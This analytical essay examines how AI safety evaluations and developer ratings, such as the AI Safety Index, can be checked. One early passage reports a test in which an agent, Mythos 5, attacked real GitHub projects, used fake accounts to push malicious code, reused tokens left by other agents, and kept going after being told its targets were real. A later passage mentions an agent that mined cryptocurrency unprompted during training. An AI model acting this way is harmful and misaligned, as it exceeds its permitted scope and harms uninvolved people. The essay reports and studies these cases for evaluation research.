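However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity. OpenAI reports that in its run, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. If the nine Mythos 5 runs were one chain of events, they are much weaker evidence than nine separate decisions. A fair comparison would have kept each agent from finding what the others had left behind.

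The set-up contributed too. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had not told the agents to avoid real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within bounds. But AISI says the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed. The report's summary doesn't show how the faulty prompts were distributed among the models, so readers can't check whether Mythos 5 received them more often than the others.

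AISI's earlier results are another reason for caution about the ranking. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs of its cyber evaluations, and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Cheating meant any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to complete the task. The order of the two companies is reversed here, but Mythos Preview is a different model from Mythos 5, and the tasks also differed. Neither result shows whose models generally stay within bounds.

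In October, follow-up work came much closer to a proper swap. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident with different models, starting each from the same point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack again in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Since everything up to that point was the same, most of this gap must come from the models.

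The replays show what each model does in that situation, but not how often it would get there. A model's overall rate is the chance that it reaches such a point multiplied by the chance that it then attacks. A model that attacks in only 10% of replays but reaches such points eight times as often as Mythos 5 would carry out nearly as many attacks. Anthropic also replayed a transcript in which Mythos 5 was known to have misbehaved, and the other models had to continue from reasoning they had not written and might never have written.

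AISI varied what the model was told. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 continued the attack even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. It often acknowledged the possible harm, but its reasoning also frequently treated real targets as simulated. Its persistence weakens the explanation that the model was simply misinformed about its surroundings, and suggests that a clearer prompt would not have been enough to stop this model in this situation.

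Even a clean swap may not explain why results differ. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. The cause could be improved training, or the newer models could have realised they were being tested. In the second case, the result would reflect an interaction between the model and the test.

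The operator mostly affected how long the activity lasted. It went on from 25 to 28 July because AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation, and it ended within about an hour of a general security alert. AISI says that in several cases only vigilant outsiders prevented a worse result, so part of the good outcome can't be credited to the model or the operator.

### Who holds which evidence

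In the crossed table, a developer can see a row, while a deployer can see only one cell. The developer knows which version of its model ran where, what the safeguards did, and whether the same failure appeared at many customers. It can also run comparisons that nobody else could. For example, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol partly through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks. But the developer usually can't see whether a patient took the wrong dose.

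Only the deployer can find that out, so Reynolds argues that the developer needs reports of failures that its own tests did not include. The deployer, in turn, needs notice when the model or its safeguards change, and a way to freeze the version it tested. If a provider won't supply enough information to determine what changed, Reynolds recommends permitting only a narrower use.

Firms like Irregular and institutes like UK AISI are well placed to compare models because they run many developers' models in the same environment, but outsiders have to trust their account. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was unintentionally available in a few interactions with its environments. A critic quoted by The Record objected that the post gave no dates, no named owners for the fixes and no criteria for verifying improvements, and that "nothing in the post is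 falsifiable by an outside reader".

Access to the developer's evidence has begun to improve. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their employer, the nonprofit evaluator METR, has since gained much more access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees can now use Anthropic's internal tools and systems and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This should help them find out what a model did and which safeguards were on. It doesn't show them what happened on a hospital's wards, so someone still has to combine the developer's records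 with the hospital's.

### How incident databases record responsibility

People often use public incident databases to compare models or companies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news reports into incidents and summarises them with AI. Its entries are useful for finding cases, but they are poor evidence of who was responsible.

The OECD's monitor has two entries on what appears to be the same event at Meta. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) attributes the event to a misconfiguration by Irregular and reports that the model altered another company's systems. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) refers to a "misconfigured AI model" and reports no damage. Someone sorting incidents by cause would therefore count the event twice, once as a fault in the environment and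 once as a fault in the model.

Anthropic's breaches also have two entries. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) dates from the end of July, and its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates from September, after further news coverage. Together they cover three incidents in six runs, so the number of entries matches neither the number of incidents nor the number of runs.

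The July entry classifies the event by industry, affected stakeholders, type of harm, business function and the system's task. It has no separate fields for the developer, the deployer or the firm that ran the test, so readers must work these out from the summary. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, is better because it lists an alleged developer and an alleged deployer for each incident, but a contractor like Irregular fits neither description well.

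A more useful entry would give the model's version, the active safeguards, who operated the system, who built the environment, and an identifier linking repeated reports of one event. It would also give the number of runs or uses in which the same thing could have happened, which usually only the operator or developer can supply. Without that number, a higher incident count may only reflect more users, or an operator that looked harder for incidents and published what it found.

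## Checking a score as a measure of the developer

A hospital that buys a chatbot also depends on the company that trained the chatbot's underlying model, and may want to know whether that company is "safe". This could mean that the company's models tend to score well on safety tests, that its practices are sound, or that its future releases will be safe. Any of these can be true without the others. A company could get excellent scores by training its models heavily on refusals while ignoring warnings from its own staff. A careful company could change its training method and release an unsafe model.

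Results from several of a developer's models can support a claim about the developer's scores, and records of its decisions can support a claim about its practices. A claim about its future releases also needs evidence that past scores or conduct predict how later models perform.

### Building a company score from its models

Suppose company A sells three models that each refuse 94% of harmful requests, while company B's three models refuse 99%, 99% and 84%. Both companies average 94%, but few buyers would consider them equally safe.

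Organisational psychologists have a similar problem when they describe a team through its members. In 1998 David Chan sorted the solutions into five "composition models", which define how an attribute of a group relates to its members:

| Chan's model | What defines the group's attribute | Meaning for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The members' average, however much they differ | How its models score on average |
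| Direct consensus | The members' average, but only if they largely agree | A standard that its models share |
| Referent shift | Members' ratings of the group, if they largely agree | Its safety culture, as its staff see it |
| Dispersion | How much the members differ | How consistent its models are |
| Process | A process in the group that parallels one in individuals | How it learns from failures |

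The additive model fits the claim that a company's models tend to score well, and A and B get the same result under it. Under direct consensus, 94% describes A but not B, because none of B's models has a refusal rate near 94%. Under the dispersion model, B's result would be its 15-point gap, which might mean that B gives only some of its products full safety training. A referent-shift score would come from asking staff whether the company delays releases for safety, rather than whether they are personally careful.

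Chan's list doesn't include the minimum, which is often the most relevant figure for misuse. Someone who wants help with a crime can try all of B's models and keep using the one that refuses only 84% of harmful requests. For people who don't seek out the weakest model, an average weighted by use is more informative. If 80% of harmful requests to B go to the weak model and 10% to each of the others, B fails on 13% of them. If only 5% go to the weak model, B fails on 1.75%, well below A's 6%.

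The minimum also penalises companies with many models. If a company's models vary around its average with a standard deviation of 2 points, the worst of 12 models will typically score about 1.2 points lower than the worst of four, even if the company takes the same care with each. A company with more models also has more chances to miss a floor that every model has to clear. To interpret either measure, readers need to know how many models a company has.

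An evaluator can also rate the developer directly, based on its policies, staffing and decisions. Direct ratings suit claims about the developer's practices, because no combination of refusal scores can establish those claims.

### Testing for a developer effect

A company average is useful for comparing companies only if a company's models resemble one another more than they resemble other companies' models. The intraclass correlation measures this. Let $V_b$ be the variance between developers and $V_w$ the variance between models from the same developer. The intraclass correlation and the reliability of an average over $k$ models are:

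$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_b}{V_b + V_w}, \qquad R_k = \frac{V_b}{V_b + V_w / k}$$

Suppose $V_b$ is 1 and $V_w$ is 3, in squared percentage points. The intraclass correlation is then 0.25, so a quarter of the variance in model scores is between developers. This is also the reliability of one model's score as a measure of its developer. Averaging the scores of four models from the same developer raises the reliability to 0.57, and averaging 12 raises it to 0.80.

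These figures assume that a developer's models are independent, but Stewart and colleagues warn that they are not. Suppose 2 of the 3 units of variance within a developer lie between model families, each built on its own base model, and 1 lies between models in the same family. Twelve models from three families then give a reliability of $1/(1 + 2/3 + 1/12) = 0.57$, the same as four unrelated models. If all 12 come from one family, the reliability is 0.32.

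A simple test for a developer effect is to shuffle the developers' names among the models many times and count how often the developers' scores differ at least as much as they do under the real names. Very small samples can't pass this test. With three developers and two models each, there are 15 ways to sort the six models into pairs, so even a perfect separation would arise by chance one time in 15.

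The test also doesn't show why developers differ. One developer's models may be newer, so the analyst should shuffle developer names only among models of similar age and capability, all scored by the same judge. An analyst could first try this on HELM Safety's published results, although most developers have fewer than eight models there.

The small number of companies limits how precisely a developer effect can be estimated, even when there are plenty of models. With four models from each of nine companies, an estimated intraclass correlation of 0.25 would have a 95% interval from 0 to about 0.67, so the data would be consistent with both no developer effect and a very strong one.

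A developer effect of this size also does little to help predict the score of a developer's next model. A forecaster who didn't know the developer would predict the overall average, and the error would have a standard deviation of 2 points. Knowing the developer's true average would reduce that only to 1.73 points, assuming the developer doesn't change its methods or priorities.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

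The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed recent rating of AI developers. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

The institute's staff gathered company documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert gave one letter grade per company per domain and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades within each domain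 and then averaged the six domain averages.

Anthropic came first in the scorecard with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't calculate how well the reviewers agreed. Good agreement can't be assumed, since the psychiatrists who rated mental-health answers disagreed badly even after training together. Some companies' overall scores are also close to a grade boundary. If three reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade by a full letter, its overall score would rise by 0.056, enough to lift Anthropic from C+ to B− or xAI from F to D−. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without revealing who gave them.

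In their comments, the reviewers disagreed about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Whether missing evidence should count against a company depends on what the rating is for, and more evidence about these companies would not settle that question.

### From benchmark scores to a company grade

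The index uses model benchmarks in its current harms domain, where they make up four of the nine indicators. One is HELM Safety, the leaderboard discussed earlier. HELM AIR uses 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, fairness, privacy and other traits. A dashboard from the Center for AI Safety combines six tests, including one that checks whether a model lies under pressure. The other five indicators cover safeguards against harmful fine-tuning, watermarks, user privacy, safety incidents and military use.

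If a reviewer weighted all nine indicators equally, the four benchmarks would count for four-ninths of one-sixth of the overall grade, or 7.4%. A company that went from F to A on all four would then gain only 0.3 points overall, which is about one step, for example from C to C+. Reviewers choose their own weights, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 16.7%.

| Company | HELM Safety | HELM AIR | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | Current harms grade |
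|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B− |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C− |
| Meta | none | none | none | none | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D− |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

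Google DeepMind and xAI have the same averages on three benchmarks, and xAI does better on the fourth, yet Google DeepMind got a C and xAI an F. In comments that explain the difference, the reviewers criticised xAI because its chatbot Grok had mass-produced sexualised images, including images of minors. Meta has no score on any of the four benchmarks, so its D− must come entirely from other evidence. Reviewers cited its record on children's safety.

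This is defensible, because real harm matters more than a refusal rate. But the grade then doesn't summarize the benchmarks, so anyone who wants to know how a company's models behave in tests has to read the grading sheets.

The benchmark tables also treat developers inconsistently. On BBQ, the bias test within HELM Safety, Google's model scored 0.00. BBQ questions have three options, so guessing would get about a third right, and a zero probably means that the marking program couldn't read the answers. Google's published average of 0.87 leaves out the zero, but Mistral's published average of 0.67 includes its BBQ score of 0.14, which is also worse than guessing. Leaving BBQ out for both companies would give Google 0.87 and Mistral about 0.80, and including it for both would give 0.70 and 0.67. Most of the published gap of 0.20 therefore comes from treating the two companies differently.

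Google's HELM AIR score has a different problem. Its average is 0.77, but its scores in the benchmark's four risk areas range from 0.81 to 0.85, and an average can't be lower than all its parts. Neither problem would change Google's overall grade much, because the benchmarks carry little weight in it, but both matter to anyone who uses the averages to compare models.

The benchmarks don't agree closely about the companies. Z.ai's model ranks first on HELM AIR but sixth of eight on HELM Safety, and the two rankings correlate at about 0.47. With eight companies, a correlation that size could easily be chance. On TrustLLM, every company except Mistral scored between 0.57 and 0.62, so the scores do little to distinguish them.

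A more basic limit is that each benchmark table has only one model per company, so readers cannot separate a developer effect from the peculiarities of that model. In the invented example, a score based on one model has a reliability of 0.25. The model also changes within the domain. The benchmark results for xAI come from Grok 4.3, while the entries on watermarks and privacy list Grok 4.2. A flagship chosen to represent a company is also not necessarily its most dangerous product. Anthropic's benchmark scores come from Opus 4.7, although the index's introduction singles out Mythos, a different Anthropic model, for its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

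The index's limitations section describes benchmark performance as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture" and acknowledges that the institute can't verify what companies report about themselves. It also acknowledges that focusing on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, which a referent-shift staff survey could measure.

The index contains evidence about companies' practices that no benchmark could provide. For example, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after the company had used it widely internally. The model that scored 0.97 on HELM Safety may therefore have exposed OpenAI's own staff and systems to risks that outsiders hadn't yet examined. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development. Findings like these are more useful for judging a company's conduct than the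 letter grade that summarises them.

### The institute's views and the companies' objections

The institute is an advocate as well as a rater. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but a reviewer without a financial conflict can still have strong views about what companies should do.

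Such views could lower every grade without changing the ranking if the reviewers are severe with all the companies. The order of the companies would then be more reliable than the letter grades. The views could also change the ranking if companies score higher for agreeing with the institute. One indicator covers whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled, and another covers the company's position on AI regulation. A company could reject both the prohibition and the regulation and still test its models carefully.

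Military use raises a similar difficulty, because people who disagree about whether military work is acceptable will disagree about the grade, however good the evidence is. Reviewers faulted Anthropic for military work even though it had refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that publishing a model's weights lets firms add safety controls that suit their use, and that open scrutiny is a check on a few companies deciding what is safe for everyone.

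Part of this objection is right. One indicator counts against companies that publish weights without protection against fine-tuning, and a score for a bare model doesn't include the controls a customer adds. But another indicator in the same domain credits companies whose models customers can run privately. Z.ai also publishes its frontier weights, and its model has the highest HELM AIR score, so publishing weights doesn't require making a model refuse less. Publishing weights also doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework.

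Companies also dispute what belongs on their record. Google DeepMind's entry includes lawsuits over deaths and self-harm linked to chatbots from Character.AI, a firm whose founders used to work at Google. The plaintiffs in one suit argued that Google was a co-creator because it had contributed money, staff and technology. Google replied that Character.AI is a separate company that designed and managed its own models. An evaluator has to decide what to treat as part of a developer before counting its failures, and should apply the same rule to every company.

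### Other ratings of developers

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter scoring method in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned eight promises that AI companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They then scored 16 companies on evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024.

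Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. They settled the rest by discussion with colleagues. Two people choosing between yes and no often agree by chance. If each researcher answered yes about 53% of the time, the average of the final scores, they would agree on about half the combinations by chance alone. On that assumption, 75.6% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

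Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises, such as companies' promise to "empower" their trust and safety teams without specifying how. Yes-or-no indicators make a rating easier to check, since a reader can look up the justification for each score, but scoring them still requires judgement. They also ignore differences of degree, so a thorough test and an adequate one both earn one point.

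OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Meta with 66.7%. Only these four companies are also in the AI Safety Index, where the order is the same except that Anthropic leads OpenAI. Random rankings of four companies would match at least this closely one time in six. OpenAI led Anthropic by only one indicator out of 30, and the two ratings used evidence from about 17 months apart. The ratings are compatible, but their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

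Other ratings measure something narrower. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to score how much developers disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. A company could do well on either rating and still release an unsafe model. That would not make the ratings wrong, since neither is meant to measure how models behave.

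Agreement among ratings would also mean less than it seems, because the raters share methods and evidence. If a company's documents mislead one rater, they may mislead all of them. The Future of Life Institute organises its grades for safety frameworks around SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers assign the grades. It also uses a list of safety research from AI Lab Watch, another project that rates companies. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and one of them, Rishi Bommasani, had worked on that index.

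### Rewarding disclosure instead of safety

Most of these ratings depend on what companies choose to publish, so a secretive company with good practices can score the same as a careless one. In the White House study, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. Some may have had strong security and kept quiet about it, perhaps because publishing the details could help a thief. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection.

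Scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, but eight of them make no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnered with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The institute's reviewers later marked Meta down on the same subject after a New Mexico jury found it liable for endangering children and ordered it to pay $375 million. The jury considered Meta's platforms as a whole, not just its AI models. Still, the contrast shows that a company can earn credit for an announced policy even when people dispute its results.

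Ten of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators are in its information-sharing domain. Removing this domain and averaging the other five leaves the companies in the same order, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are almost tied. But disclosure matters in the other domains too, because reviewers can't give credit for an evaluation or a whistleblowing policy they don't know about.

The five companies that answered the institute's survey are also the top five in the index. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions. Answering may also raise a company's grade, both because it gives reviewers more evidence and because taking part is itself an indicator. Reviewers could separate these explanations by grading the same companies with and without the survey answers. If the grades of those five fell sharply without the answers, much of their lead would depend on having replied.

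Disclosure is still useful because it lets outsiders find mistakes and hold a company to its promises, and a company that refuses to publish anything gives buyers little reason to trust it. The only problem is treating a disclosure score as a measure of the risk from the company's models. A rating could avoid this by reporting "no evidence" separately from "evidence of bad practice", since an F can mean either.

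### Whether company grades predict incidents

The strongest support for a company grade would be evidence that companies with better grades later cause less harm. None of these ratings has such evidence, and the nine companies in the index are too few for a convincing test. With nine companies, a correlation between grades and incidents must be at least 0.67 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A study would have an 80% chance of finding a significant correlation only if the true correlation were about 0.8. For the same chance of detecting a more plausible correlation of 0.4, it would need about 47 companies.

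The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index since November 2024, but they are of limited help in checking the scores, because a company's results in successive editions are not independent and the index itself changes. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh, while the institute has added a company, a reviewer and two indicators. Some of the movement probably reflects real changes at the companies, but readers can't tell how much from the grades alone.

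A test of the index also needs incidents that came to light after 3 June 2026, because the grades already count the past incidents that reviewers knew about. The first such cases are the opposite of what a valid index would predict. Companies disclosed that summer that models from four developers had broken into outside systems during tests. The four were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which hold the top four places in the index.

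These accidents don't show that good grades make a company more dangerous. The companies involved build some of the most capable models and pay outside firms to test them for hacking ability, which creates opportunities for such accidents. They also investigated and confirmed what had happened, and companies that investigate more thoroughly have more to report. The index's list of earlier incidents also depends on what companies look for and disclose. Alibaba's entry, for example, describes an agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being told to, which is public knowledge because Alibaba's researchers reported it in a paper.

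The incidents on that list are also too different to count together. They include lawsuits over suicides, a DeepSeek database left open to the internet, the theft of source code from Mistral, and a state-backed group's use of Anthropic's coding tool for espionage. Good security practices might predict fewer thefts but have no effect on how a chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager. A study should therefore choose one kind of harm in advance and compare it with the part of the grade that ought to predict it.

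Researchers could get an answer sooner by predicting something more common than a serious incident. For example, an independent team could attack every major release from each company with the same methods and budget, and record how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Raters would publish their grades before the results came in. If the grades predicted those results better than each company's previous test scores did, a buyer would have some reason to use the grades to judge a model that nobody has tested yet.
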